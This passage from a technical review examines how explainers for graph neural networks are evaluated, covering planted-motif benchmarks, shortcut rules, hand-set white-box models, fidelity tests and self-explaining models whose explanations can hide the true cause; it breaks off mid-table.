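- If there is only one shortest path, deleting any of its edges makes the distance longer and changes the correct label, so no edge on the path is redundant. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) follows the advice of Faber and colleagues and scores only nodes with a unique path.
- A model can assign the class "5 or more" by default when it finds no infected node nearby. He and colleagues leave this class out because it has no ground-truth path.
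- The architecture fits the task. A four-layer model can reach an infected node four steps away, which is the longest distance it has to recognise. By default, the code also passes every layer's representations to the final classifier, so the classifier can use the layer at which the infection first appears.
- The path is hard to find by accident. A typical target has roughly 280 nodes within four steps, about 14 of them infected, and the path contains at most four edges.

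The path still isn't the complete reason for the label. A node at distance three also has no infected nodes at distance one or two, and a mask over existing edges can't show their absence. A shortest-path search would also find the correct answer without using the model, though an explainer is less likely to contain such a search by accident than a preference for nearby edges.

The model that He and colleagues trained classified every node in its test graph correctly. They then used an algorithm that follows the model's gradients backwards through the layers to find the most influential path for each node. This path matched the true one for 99.07% of the nodes, compared with 91.12% for an earlier approximate method. This is better evidence than accuracy alone that the model relies on the true path, because the algorithm's result is based on the model's own calculations and could have been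 any of many wrong paths.

A small change to the infection task can bring the original problem back. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses Faber and colleagues' code to create the graph, then simulates an epidemic in which each carrier infects its neighbours with some probability. The model predicts who will be infected at the end, and the ground truth is the chain of infections that occurred in the simulation. But the model receives only the graph and the initial carriers, so it can't determine which of several likely chains occurred. If two carriers could each have reached a person by equally short routes, a faithful explanation might include both, while the ground truth includes only the one that occurred.

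In the community benchmark, the model predicts which densely connected group a node belongs to. The evidence is spread over many neighbours instead of a compact motif, so the benchmark tests whether explainers can identify a cause with no fixed shape.

The negative-evidence benchmark tests whether an explainer can separate evidence against a prediction from edges that don't matter. In the version by He and colleagues, each graph has 2,000 nodes, of which ten are red, ten are blue and the rest are grey. The model predicts whether a node has more red neighbours or more blue ones. It has one linear layer and no bias term, so it can't predict either colour by default, and its output for node $v$ is essentially

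$$z_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} \omega_{uv}\, w_u, \qquad w_{\text{red}} = 1,\quad w_{\text{blue}} = -1,\quad w_{\text{grey}} = 0$$

where $\omega_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge, normally 1. A node with three red neighbours, one blue and five grey has $z_v = 2$, so the prediction is red.

GNNExplainer adjusts the edge weights to make "red" as likely as possible. It keeps the red edges at 1 because they make "red" more likely, and lowers the blue edge to 0 because it makes "red" less likely. The five grey edges have no effect on the prediction, but the size penalty pushes them to 0 as well. The finished mask therefore doesn't distinguish the blue edge, which counted against the prediction, from the irrelevant grey ones. The plain gradient correctly gives 1 for the red edges, −1 for the blue edge and 0 for the grey edges.

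He and colleagues show that this follows from the way GNNExplainer works. A rule that marks every edge whose gradient is clearly positive reproduced its masks almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means that two masks are proportional. As a remedy for two-class tasks, they suggest running GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as its target to reveal the negative evidence. Subtracting the second mask from the first gives a cosine similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients.

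Chaszczewicz reports that in Faber and colleagues' own tests, PGM-Explainer did poorly, GNNExplainer had mixed results and no method did well on all three benchmarks. These failures are easier to attribute to the explainers than failures on BA-Shapes, because the benchmarks leave the models fewer other ways to reach their predictions. In the negative evidence benchmark, the model is also simple enough that one can read the correct answer from its weights.

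### When the standard defence holds

Most planted-motif tests assume that an accurate model must have learned the motif. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) says that models "must capture such patterns for a successful training". *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* likewise assumes that a well-trained GNN "should follow those predefined explanations". The assumption is tempting because it is so difficult to determine what a model actually relied on. *Zorro* (2021), which introduces an explainer of the same name, describes collecting the true explanation of a prediction as "akin to asking the trained model what it was thinking about".

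High accuracy can show that a model relies on the planted motif only if every rule that doesn't use the motif would be less accurate. BA-2motifs fails this condition, since the GESN classified every graph correctly, apparently by using the average number of edges. Careful controls can rule out such alternative rules one at a time, though the obvious control doesn't always work.

Varying the size of the base graph in BA-2motifs stops the total number of edges from identifying the class, but a model can still use the difference between the numbers of edges and nodes. Because the base is a tree, a cycle graph always has as many edges as nodes, and a house graph always has one more edge than nodes. A model can detect this by subtracting 2 from each node's number of edges and adding up the results, which gives 0 for every cycle graph and 2 for every house graph. Longa and colleagues gave the two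 classes of their Grid dataset the same average number of nodes. If the base graph is a tree, the average number of edges per node still separates those classes perfectly, because it is always below 2 without a grid and above 2 with one.

A better control adds zero to five random edges to each base graph, chosen independently of the label. A cycle graph then has zero to five more edges than nodes, and a house graph has one to six more. The best possible rule based on the difference between edge and node counts is right only 58% of the time. If a model still classifies nearly all graphs correctly, it must be using something else. The experimenter also has to check that the random edges haven't created extra houses or five-node cycles.

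Near misses provide a stricter test. One example is the graph made by joining each of two nodes to the same three others. It has five nodes and six edges, with three nodes that have two edges each and two that have three. A house has the same counts, but its two three-edge nodes are neighbours, while those in the near miss are not. A GNN can detect that difference in two layers. If a model trained on houses and cycles labels the near miss "house", it may have learned to use the edge counts but not how the edges are connected. Including such graphs as a separate class in training would penalise the model for confusing them with houses.

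Agreement between models is only limited evidence that they rely on the planted motif. Ten models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, may all learn the same shortcut, especially if it is easier to learn than the motif. Comparing different architectures is more informative, and Fontanesi and colleagues recommend testing several. But all ordinary GNNs share the Weisfeiler–Leman limit, and their explanations may also agree because the explainer favours certain structures regardless of the model. Disagreement is more useful because it is a sign that at least one model may be using a different rule.

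HouseColors comes closest to satisfying the defence. The average number of edges per node has the same range in both classes, and each house colour can be evidence for its own class. All three architectures were perfectly accurate, and their explanations matched the motif with ROC AUCs of at least 0.94 for Integrated Gradients and 0.99 for CAM. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the models relied on the coloured nodes of the houses. It is less certain that they needed the house shape, because a model might respond to any cluster of green nodes. Rearranging the same coloured nodes and checking whether the prediction changes would help to settle this.

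Controls like these can exclude only the shortcuts that the experimenter thinks of. The average-degree rule went unnoticed in popular datasets even though one line of code can check for it. Because a trained model may still use some other shortcut, there is good reason to consider models whose weights the experimenter sets by hand. The experimenter then knows the model's rule before running any explainer.

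## Can the true cause be built into the model instead of assumed?

An experimenter who sets a network's weights by hand can work out which parts of a graph affect each prediction. Those parts then replace the planted motif as the correct answer. Such a network is called a white-box model. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists linear models, decision trees and small neural networks with hand-set parameters among the typical choices for testing explainers.

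In *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers* (2024), Monti, Bajardi and colleagues used the approach for node classification. They started from the idea that an explainer should be able to detect whether a model relies on a particular feature. They built three types of white-box classifier and proved that the features that can change a classification are the ones they had defined as important.

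This needs a proof because a feature can have a nonzero weight and still never affect the prediction. Suppose a model predicts class 1 when $10x_1 + x_2 > 5$, and both features are either 0 or 1. The second feature changes the total but can't change the class.

Monti and colleagues tested several explainers on synthetic and real data and found that the explainers often react counter-intuitively to easily overlooked technical details. One such detail, the scale of the weights, mattered in a later benchmark for edges.

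### A network that counts votes

Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025), in *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, built a GNN that imitates label propagation, a simple method in which unlabelled nodes repeatedly adopt the majority label of their neighbours. With two classes, red and blue, a red node starts as $(1,0)$, a blue node as $(0,1)$ and an unlabelled node as $(0,0)$. The first layer computes

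$$H_v^{(1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)} X_u W\Big), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $X_u$ is the starting label of node $u$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. A node with $a$ red neighbours and $b$ blue ones gets $(a-b,\ b-a)$ before the ReLU, so only the winning colour remains. Later layers do the same with the previous layer's results, after scaling each to length 1 so that every neighbour has one vote. The output is the probability of red, $\sigma(H_v^{(L)} w^\top)$ with $w = (1,-1)$.

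Suppose an unlabelled target T has three neighbours, J, K and L, which get their own votes from other nodes:

| Neighbour | Votes it receives | Result before ReLU | Vote it passes to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 red | (1, −1) | Red |
| K | 2 red, 1 blue | (1, −1) | Red |
| L | 1 red, 2 blue | (−1, 1) | Blue |

T receives two red votes and one blue, so its final representation is $(1,0)$ and the probability of red is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$.

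### Which edges are important?

Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson define importance by removal. If the model predicts class $c$ for node $v$ in a graph with edges $E$, a set of edges $A$ is an important subgraph when

$$p_c(E \setminus A,\, v) \le 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad p_c(E \setminus B,\, v) > 0.5 \ \text{ for every } B \subsetneq A$$

Removing an entire important subgraph changes the prediction, but removing only part of it doesn't. A tie counts as a change. The axiom requires every edge in at least one important subgraph to get a larger absolute score than every edge that is in none.

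In the example, removing the edge from J to T leaves one red vote and one blue, so the probability falls to 0.5. That edge is therefore an important subgraph by itself. So is the edge from K to T, and so is the red edge into J, because J has no vote without it. The last two of the five important edges are K's red edges, because removing either one leaves K with a tie and therefore no vote.

The other five aren't. Removing L's edge to T, or the blue edges into K and L, never hurts red. Removing the red edge into L changes nothing either, because L votes blue with or without it.

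If L is removed, T has two red votes and no blue ones. Deleting any single edge then leaves the prediction unchanged, so deleting edges one at a time would not identify any as important. Under the removal definition, the same five edges are still important, because each belongs to a pair whose removal produces a tie. This is an advantage of the definition, since the model also uses backup evidence.

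For the two-layer model, Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson prove that two kinds of edge are important: those that bring the target a vote for the predicted class, and those that bring a vote for that class to a neighbour that then votes the same way.

However, the list is incomplete. Suppose T has one neighbour that votes red and another, D, that receives one red vote and one blue. D is tied, so the first neighbour's vote makes T red. Deleting D's red edge makes D vote blue, which leaves T tied. That edge is an important subgraph by itself, but it isn't on the list because D didn't vote red. If the benchmark's ground truth follows the list, it counts such edges as wrong. Ties could be fairly common in the sparsest test graphs, where a node has only about four labelled neighbours.

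### Scores on random graphs and citation networks

The random graphs were Erdős–Rényi graphs with 1,000 nodes and edge probabilities of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05, so nodes had about 5, 10 and 50 neighbours on average. Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson gave 80% of the nodes random labels, then rewired a third of the edges from labelled nodes to lead to nodes with the same label. They explained predictions for 100 unlabelled nodes in each graph and scored the edges within two steps of each target.

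They ran five explainers: Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer, SubgraphX, LRP and Deconvolution, which traces the output back through the network while suppressing negative signals. SubgraphX was much slower than the others and gave worse results. They attribute this to SubgraphX choosing nodes first and then returning all the edges between them.

They show the random-graph scores for the other four as plots rather than exact figures. The main patterns were:

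- On sparse graphs, explainers repeatedly gave credit to certain unimportant edges. At $p = 0.01$, the false positive rate was close to zero for scores above zero, but precision still varied considerably.
- At $p = 0.05$, several explainers did worse. GNNExplainer was relatively stable, while LRP and Deconvolution fell behind Integrated Gradients.

Like Himmelhuber and colleagues, Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson prefer PR AUC to ROC AUC when most edges are unimportant.

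They also tested a version with more than two classes on three citation networks, where nodes are papers and edges are citations. These are the mean PR AUCs before and after a correction for the misleading edges:

| Network | GNNExplainer | Integrated Gradients | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.991 → 0.995 | 0.995 → 1.000 | 0.913 → 0.997 | 0.994 → 1.000 |
| PubMed | 0.991 → 0.991 | 0.988 → 0.998 | 0.953 → 0.987 | 0.989 → 1.000 |
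| OGBN-ArXiv | 0.953 → 0.958 | 0.921 → 0.969 | 0.657 → 0.962 | 0.975 → 0.992 |

Scores were lower on OGBN-ArXiv, which is larger and denser. The near-perfect scores on Cora and PubMed may be partly due to an easy task. When most neighbours belong to the target's class, a large share of the edges that can reach the target are important, so even random guessing gets a higher PR AUC.

### Two faults and their fixes

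The first fault is that explainers often gave high scores to edges like the red one into L. That edge supports red, but L votes blue, so the support never reaches T.

The proposed correction follows the messages passed along edges, so if an explainer treats the edge from L to T as unimportant, the correction also lowers the scores of the edges leading into L. The cut-off for "unimportant" is 0 for methods with positive and negative scores, and 0.5 for GNNExplainer. On the random graphs, the correction helped every method except GNNExplainer. GNNExplainer marked the whole misleading path as important, so the correction left those scores unchanged.

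The correction comes from the same theory as the ground truth, so the improvement is partly built in. It also fails for the tied neighbour D, whose red edge matters but whose edge to T doesn't. In a trained model, an edge into L might also affect the target by another route. The correction is therefore most reliable in a two-layer model whose votes are rarely tied.

The second fault is numerical. Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson found that LRP and Deconvolution gave many edges scores very close to zero in dense graphs, and traced this to the size of the model's weights. For example, if a target has 35 red votes and 15 blue ones, the model computes $\sigma(20)$, where the sigmoid's slope is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Multiplying every edge's score by this slope wouldn't change the ranking, but 32-bit arithmetic can round $\sigma(20)$ to exactly 1 and the slope to 0, which leaves every edge tied.

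Integrated Gradients is less vulnerable because it also uses slopes from points where the input is only partly present and the sigmoid isn't yet flat.

Multiplying the weights by a factor below 1 fixes this. With a factor of 0.25, the model computes $\sigma(5)$, where the slope is 0.0066. All the classifications stay the same because the winning vote is still positive. On the dense random graph, scaling brought the corrected Deconvolution scores close to those of Integrated Gradients, and LRP improved similarly.

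Scaling down all the weights in a trained network could change its predictions, because the bias terms would stay the same while the votes shrank. An experimenter can usually avoid the flat part of the sigmoid more simply by explaining the sigmoid's input instead of its output.

### What the removal definition leaves open

The definition can mark many edges as important. If each of the 35 red neighbours above has 30 red votes of its own, it marks 1,085 edges, although cutting 20 of the target's own edges would be enough to change the prediction. The axiom doesn't rank these edges, and it treats an edge that could change the prediction alone the same as one that needs 19 others. This is a sensible standard for testing whether an explainer misses evidence, but a person reading an explanation would want a much shorter list.

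The axiom also conflicts with explainers that look for one sufficient cause. If a model accepts either of two motifs and a graph contains both, changing the prediction requires breaking both. Edges from both motifs are then important, so an explainer that returns only one motif violates the axiom. The same explanation would get a perfect score under the coverage rate that Huang and colleagues proposed.

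Using absolute scores causes another problem. In the example with J, K and L, the gradient for L's edge to T is as large as the gradient for J's edge, but negative, because L counts against red. The gradient describes the model accurately, but its absolute value breaks the axiom, since L's edge is unimportant and should score lower than J's. The plots suggest that the experiments ranked edges by signed scores, which avoids the problem.

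Removal also leaves out additions, such as a second blue neighbour that would end T's red majority. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) compares explainers that can add edges as well as remove them.

### Do hand-set models resemble trained ones?

Label propagation is a rule that a GNN could plausibly learn, but a trained network wouldn't necessarily implement it with the same neat weights. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, provide the best evidence on how much this matters. They set the weights of 14 GNNs by hand, each to detect a particular group of atoms in real molecules. For a message from atom $i$ to atom $j$, they use

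$$m_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i^\top W_{\text{from}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j^\top W_{\text{to}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(e_{ij}^\top W_e)$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ describe the atoms, $e_{ij}$ describes the bond, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The message is zero unless the sender, the receiver and the bond are all of the right type. The networks made no mistakes on millions of molecules, including ones chosen because they resembled the target group.

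Integrated Gradients did best. With the more favourable of two output functions, it ranked the correct atoms perfectly in every molecule for 11 of the 14 networks. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer mostly did no better than guessing. Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 GNNExplainer settings on one molecule with a simple motif, and none gave a correct explanation.

They then built four versions of one network. All of them detect a carbon atom that has exactly one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to another atom. On ordinary molecular inputs they follow the same rule, but the explainers' results differ widely:

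| Version | Layers | What the network does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | Checks both bonds at the carbon | Integrated Gradients is always perfect; PGExplainer usually is |
| Second | 2 | Checks the oxygen first, then the carbon | PGExplainer is always perfect |
| Third | 3 | Passes the result on to the carbon's neighbours | PGExplainer is perfect for 5% of molecules |
| Fourth | 6 | Repeats redundant checks of neighbouring atoms | Integrated Gradients is perfect for 7.6% of molecules |

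"Perfect" here means a ROC AUC of 1. The averages are high even in the last two rows, at 0.983 and 0.97, so most of the errors are small.

PGExplainer gets these results because it relies on the atoms' final representations. The second version marks only the carbon, which makes the correct edges easy to recognise. The third marks the carbon's neighbours instead, and those atoms also have edges that lead out of the group.

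This experiment is strong evidence against ranking explainers by their scores on hand-set models, since changing the weights can reverse the result even when the rule stays the same. Matuszek and colleagues also warn against such rankings, and say that how often these failures occur in trained GNNs is an open question. A white-box test can show that an explainer fails on a model that works correctly, and often why it fails.

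Matuszek and colleagues also built a network from a more conventional type of layer, GINEConv. It detects a carbon–oxygen double bond together with a fluorine atom attached to anything. The best explainer's mean ROC AUC was 0.79, and only 3 of its 9,999 explanations were perfect. Most methods missed the atom attached to the fluorine. That atom has to be present to receive the fluorine's message, but its own features add nothing to the result. Removing the atom would therefore change the prediction, but changing its features might not. Even with every weight known, the experimenter has to decide which of these two tests determines whether an atom is a cause.

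When a molecule contains several copies of the group, the ground truth in *WOMBAT* includes all of them. Matuszek and colleagues point out that a smaller explanation, made of one complete copy and an atom from each of the others, could meet both of the usual removal tests. The complete copy is enough to preserve the prediction, and removing all the atoms in the explanation would probably destroy it. They reject this explanation as unintuitive. Their choice is reasonable, but it depends on what people want from an explanation and isn't determined by the model's weights.

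### Intervening on a trained model

An experimenter can keep the trained model and test whether it uses the planted motif before scoring any explainer. The basic check is to delete the motif, or swap it for the other class's motif, and see whether the prediction changes accordingly.

Swapping the motif is usually better than deleting it. Deleting a cycle leaves a graph with no motif, a kind that may be absent from the training data, and a model that predicts "cycle" by default would still give the same answer. Replacing the cycle with a house, on the same base and with the same link, produces a graph that resembles the training data and has a known correct label.

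A swap alone can still miss a shortcut. The edge-counting network from the first section, which predicts "house" if its nodes' neighbour counts total more than 25, passes the basic swap but fails two other checks:

| Change to a twelve-node house graph | Total | Edge-counting network | Model that uses the motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | House | House |
| Swap the house for a cycle | 24 | Cycle | Cycle |
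| Swap it and add an edge within the base | 26 | House | Cycle |
| Keep the house and remove an end node from the base | 24 | Cycle | House |

The third check also catches a model that uses the number of edges minus the number of nodes, because the added edge keeps that difference the same. The edge creates a loop in the base, so the training graphs should include some random extra edges too. Otherwise, a wrong prediction might only mean that the graph was unlike those in training.

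Wang and Shen's House-X test was a check of this kind, and it could reveal a loose rule because the substitute motifs resembled the real one. Swapping a house for a cycle shows only that the model responds to some difference between the two, not that all six edges of the house belong in the ground-truth mask.

On a small graph, the experimenter can find out which edges belong in the ground truth by applying the removal definition. A graph with 13 edges has 8,191 possible sets of edges to remove, and a computer can run the model on all of them. The minimal sets that change the prediction are then a ground truth for the trained model itself. For the edge-counting network, removing any one edge lowers the total to 24, so all 13 edges are important. With no unimportant edges to rank them against, ROC AUC would be undefined, which is much better than a misleading score computed against the house.

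The search soon becomes impractical because each extra edge doubles the number of sets. Other strict definitions have similar problems. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) finds that faithful explanations and prime implicants (minimal parts of the input that guarantee the prediction) are intractable to find and can be prohibitively large. White-box models avoid the search because the experimenter can derive the answer from the rule.

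They also avoid the usual problem with deletion, because the voting network applies the same rule to fragments as to whole graphs. A trained model may treat fragments differently, so for it, swaps between complete graphs like those in its training data give more trustworthy, though less detailed, results.

The experimenter should choose the swaps and the required pass rate before running any explainer. If the model fails, they should change the training graphs or the model, because a better explainer can't make the planted mask correct.

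## Do motif scores agree with tests of the model's behaviour and with results on real graphs?

A motif score compares an explanation with the motif the experimenter planted. Fidelity tests, also called faithfulness tests, check how the model's output changes when part of the graph is missing. They don't require a known answer, so researchers can also use them on real graphs. The two approaches sometimes rank explainers in the same order, but the evidence for this is limited, and fidelity tests also have serious problems.

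### Removing the explanation, or everything else

One fidelity test removes the explanation from the graph, and the other removes everything except the explanation. Suppose a model $f$ makes $N$ predictions, and $S_i$ is the explanation for its prediction on graph $G_i$. Amara and colleagues define the two scores in essentially this form:

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(G_i \setminus S_i) \neq f(G_i)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(S_i) \neq f(G_i)\big]$$

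Fid⁺ is the share of predictions that change when the explanation is removed, so a high value means the explanations are necessary. Fid⁻ is the share that change when only the explanation is kept, so a low value means the explanations are sufficient. Other versions measure the change in predicted probability instead. Amara and colleagues combine Fid⁺ and 1 − Fid⁻ in a harmonic mean, the characterization score, which is low if either term is low.

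Using both tests can reveal that an explanation with a perfect motif score is incorrect. The edge-counting network from the first section predicts "house" only if its nodes' neighbour counts total more than 25. An explanation made up of the six house edges would get a perfect motif score. It also passes the removal test, because the remaining seven edges give a total of only 14 and the prediction changes to "cycle". But it fails the keep-only test, because the house alone gives a total of 12. Only the whole graph passes both tests, and it is the correct explanation of this network.

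Fidelity is less helpful when many explanations pass. Suppose another model predicts "house" for the same graph whenever it finds the house's triangle or its square, and follows this rule on fragments too:

| Explanation | Enough on its own? | Does removing it change the prediction? | Motif recall | Motif precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Square | Yes | Yes | 0.67 | 1.00 |
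| Whole house | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whole graph | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Edge A–B | No | Yes | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The first four explanations have perfect fidelity, but only one of them matches the motif.

### Four explainers in the same order

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence that fidelity tracks motif scores. It introduces CF², a mask-learning method that penalises an explanation for failing either fidelity test, and compares it with GNNExplainer, CF-GNNExplainer and Gem on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of real molecules with a known motif.

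These are their results on BA-Shapes, in per cent. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the shares of explanations that pass each test.

| Explainer | Motif F1 | Pass the removal test | Pass the keep-only test | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 66.6 | 76.7 | 68.2 | 72.1 |
| Gem | 64.2 | 61.4 | 52.3 | 56.5 |
| GNNExplainer | 60.1 | 72.2 | 45.6 | 55.9 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 56.8 | 75.3 | 41.1 | 53.2 |

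The combined score ranks the explainers in the same order as F1 on all three datasets (rank correlation 1.00). Tan and colleagues conclude that fidelity can replace motif scores when nobody knows the correct explanation.

That conclusion relies on very few comparisons. Four explainers can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect match on one dataset would happen by chance one time in 24. Matches on three datasets are less likely to be chance, but they all involve the same four explainers and the same kind of model, a three-layer GCN.

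The agreement also comes entirely from the keep-only test, which by itself ranks the explainers in the same order as F1 on every dataset. The removal test has a rank correlation of zero with F1 on BA-Shapes and on the molecules. On Tree-Cycles, it gives all four explainers a score of 100%.

Explanation size may account for some of the agreement. On Tree-Cycles, CF-GNNExplainer returned an average of 3.4 edges for a six-edge cycle. An explanation that small has low recall and is also unlikely to preserve the prediction. The other three explainers returned about six edges, and Tan and colleagues had given two of them the motif's true size.

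Good motif recovery doesn't guarantee good fidelity either, as the earlier results for GNNExplainer on roof nodes illustrate.

### Graphs unlike the training data

In fidelity tests, as with deletion in the first section, a prediction may change only because the altered graph is unlike those the model was trained on. *GInX-Eval* addresses this by retraining the model on altered graphs.

Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, also used retraining. They kept only the highest-ranked edges of every training graph, trained a new network on these reduced graphs, and measured its accuracy on unaltered test graphs. They did the same with the lowest-ranked edges. If the explainer is good, a few top-ranked edges should be enough to train an accurate network, and a few bottom-ranked edges should not.

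On BA-2motifs with a GCN, the four explainers behaved very differently:

- PGExplainer and SubgraphX did well with both the top and the bottom edges.
- GradCAM's top edges trained an accurate network, but so did its bottom edges, because it often left one of the two motifs out of the top.
- GNNExplainer did about as well as a random ranking.

These results didn't carry over to other settings. Rezaei and colleagues created BA-3motifs by adding a third class, with a triangle, to BA-2motifs, and PGExplainer did no better than random on it. When they used a GIN on BA-2motifs, PGExplainer missed one of the two motifs, while GradCAM found both.

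The study gives stronger evidence that explainer rankings are unstable than that motif scores are wrong. In its example explanations, PGExplainer did well on the retraining test where it highlighted whole motifs and badly where it missed them, so retraining and motif recovery agree in those cases.

Another limitation of retraining is that it tests whether the edges contain enough information to train a new network, not whether the original model used them. Rezaei and colleagues used GradCAM's explanations of a GIN to train both a new GIN and a new GCN. When they kept 30% of the edges, the GCN learned much more than the GIN from the same explanations.

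Details of the procedure can matter even more. Removing most of a molecule's bonds leaves many atoms with none, but a network can still learn from which atoms are present. On MUTAG, accuracy with very few bonds was 65% when those atoms stayed in the graph and 17% when the researchers deleted them. Networks can also learn from what an explainer leaves out. If the explainer drops the motif only from house graphs, a network could learn to label graphs with no motif as "house". Rezaei and colleagues tested on unaltered graphs partly to stop such a cue from helping.

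### What the tests fail to penalise

Adding irrelevant edges to an explanation may not change its score on a removal test. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, give the example of a one-layer model that classifies the first node in a long line. Only the edge to the second node can affect the prediction. Removing that edge cuts the first node off from the rest, and so does removing every edge in the line. The correct explanation, which contains only that edge, therefore gets the same Fid⁺ as one that contains the whole line.

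Azzolin and colleagues found the same weakness in practice on Motif2, a dataset with planted motifs, using explanations from the self-explaining model GSAT. A version of the removal test that deletes random parts of the explanation gave explanations 18 out of 100 when they contained 30% of the edges and 21 when they contained 90%. They propose deleting a fixed number of edges instead, so that an explanation full of irrelevant edges is less likely to lose an important one. With this change, the score fell from 54 to 34 as the explanations grew.

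The result of a sufficiency test also depends on how the test alters the rest of the graph. When Azzolin and colleagues combined random edge removal with swapping in the rest of another graph, the model LECI scored 81 and GSAT scored 78. When they only removed random edges, GSAT scored 84 and LECI scored 82. These gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs, so the reversal could be chance. But the paper also proves that the choice of alteration can change an explanation's score by as much as the scale allows.

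Perfect faithfulness may not be desirable. For GNNs that preserve every difference between their inputs, Azzolin and colleagues prove that the only explanation that is both strictly sufficient and strictly necessary is the node's whole receptive field in node classification, or the whole graph in graph classification. An explainer could return that without looking at the model's weights. A useful explanation of such a model has to leave out edges with a small effect.

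Short explanations have the opposite problem. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves that a minimal explanation of a class can have a faithfulness of zero. For example, if a graph contains two houses and either is enough for the prediction, an explanation with only one house passes the keep-only test but fails the removal test. Its faithfulness is zero because it is the harmonic mean of the two results.

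A model that predicts one class by default can make the tests meaningless. If it predicts "cycle" for almost any graph, it will also do so for almost any fragment, so even random edges pass the keep-only test. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) reports that faithfulness scores were unreliable for a model that predicted the majority class too often, especially on BA-2motifs.

### Two ways to remove an edge

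"Removing an edge" can mean deleting it from the graph or keeping it and setting its message to zero. Suppose a layer averages the messages that a node receives from three neighbours, and the messages are 9, 3 and 3, so the output is 5. If an evaluator deletes the last two edges, only the first message is left and the output rises to 9. If the evaluator sets those two messages to zero instead, the layer still divides by three and the output falls to 3.

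*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* proves that the two interventions are equivalent if zero messages never change how a layer combines its inputs and the weight of each message doesn't depend on which other edges exist. GIN meets both conditions because it adds messages up. GCN scales messages by how many edges the nodes have, and GATv2 sets attention weights by comparing a node's neighbours, so the choice of intervention can matter for both.

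To measure how much the choice of intervention matters, the researchers used Integrated Gradients to rank the edges twice for each prediction, once for each intervention. They then tested both rankings under both interventions, removing up to half of the edges and measuring how far the model's output for the predicted class fell. They used nine datasets, models with two to five layers, and ten training seeds for each depth.

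As expected, the intervention made no difference for GIN beyond rounding error. For GCN and GATv2, the gap between the two rankings depended on the evaluator's intervention in 10 of 11 dataset-model combinations. In nine of the 11, each ranking scored higher under the intervention used to build it.

All seven combinations with real datasets followed this pattern, but only two of the four with planted motifs did. The table shows the GCN results for those four. A positive number means the ranking built for the evaluator's intervention scored higher.

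| Dataset | Evaluator deletes edges | Evaluator silences messages |
|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes | 1.49 | 1.63 |
| Spurious-Motif | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Synth-Dist | −0.11 | 1.24 |
| BA-2motifs | −0.55 | 0.29 |

On Synth-Dist, the ranking built by silencing messages scored higher under both interventions, but its lead was much larger when the intervention was also silencing messages. BA-2motifs was the only combination where the study found no clear dependence on the intervention. A dependence did appear there when the researchers measured the predicted probability instead of the raw output, or removed both directions of an edge together.

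The results for GNNExplainer are less clear. The score of an unchanged ranking depended on the evaluator's intervention in seven of the 11 combinations, but restarting the explainer on the same graph often gave a very different ranking.

A comparison of explainers on a GCN can therefore favour whichever method uses the same intervention as the evaluator. For example, PyTorch Geometric's version of GNNExplainer silences messages, so an evaluator who deletes edges tests it with a different intervention. A motif score avoids this problem because it doesn't require running the model again.

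### Explanations that hide the cause

A self-explaining GNN usually has an extractor, which selects part of the graph as the explanation, and a classifier, which makes a prediction from that part. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin and colleagues show that this design doesn't guarantee faithful explanations, because the extractor can predict the label itself and encode it in the part it selects.

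In the simplest dataset used by Azzolin and colleagues, the label depends on whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which carry no information about the label. An extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier predicts "positive" from violet and "negative" from green. The model's predictions are always correct, but its explanations never include a red or blue node. Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a solution can be optimal for several popular self-explaining models.

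Fidelity tests can fail to detect a misleading explanation. Suppose a graph has five red nodes and three blue ones, so the explanation is the green node. The keep-only test leaves just the green node. Red and blue are then tied at zero, so the extractor selects green again and the prediction stays the same. Deleting edges doesn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't change the number of red or blue nodes.

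To test this on a larger scale, Azzolin and colleagues trained models to give irrelevant explanations on purpose. These highlighted background pixels in images of digits and punctuation in sentences, for example, with both kinds of data converted to graphs. In most cases accuracy was close to that of normally trained models. They then measured how often each test rejected the false explanations. These are the percentages for GSAT:

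| Test | Coloured nodes | Digit images | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 |
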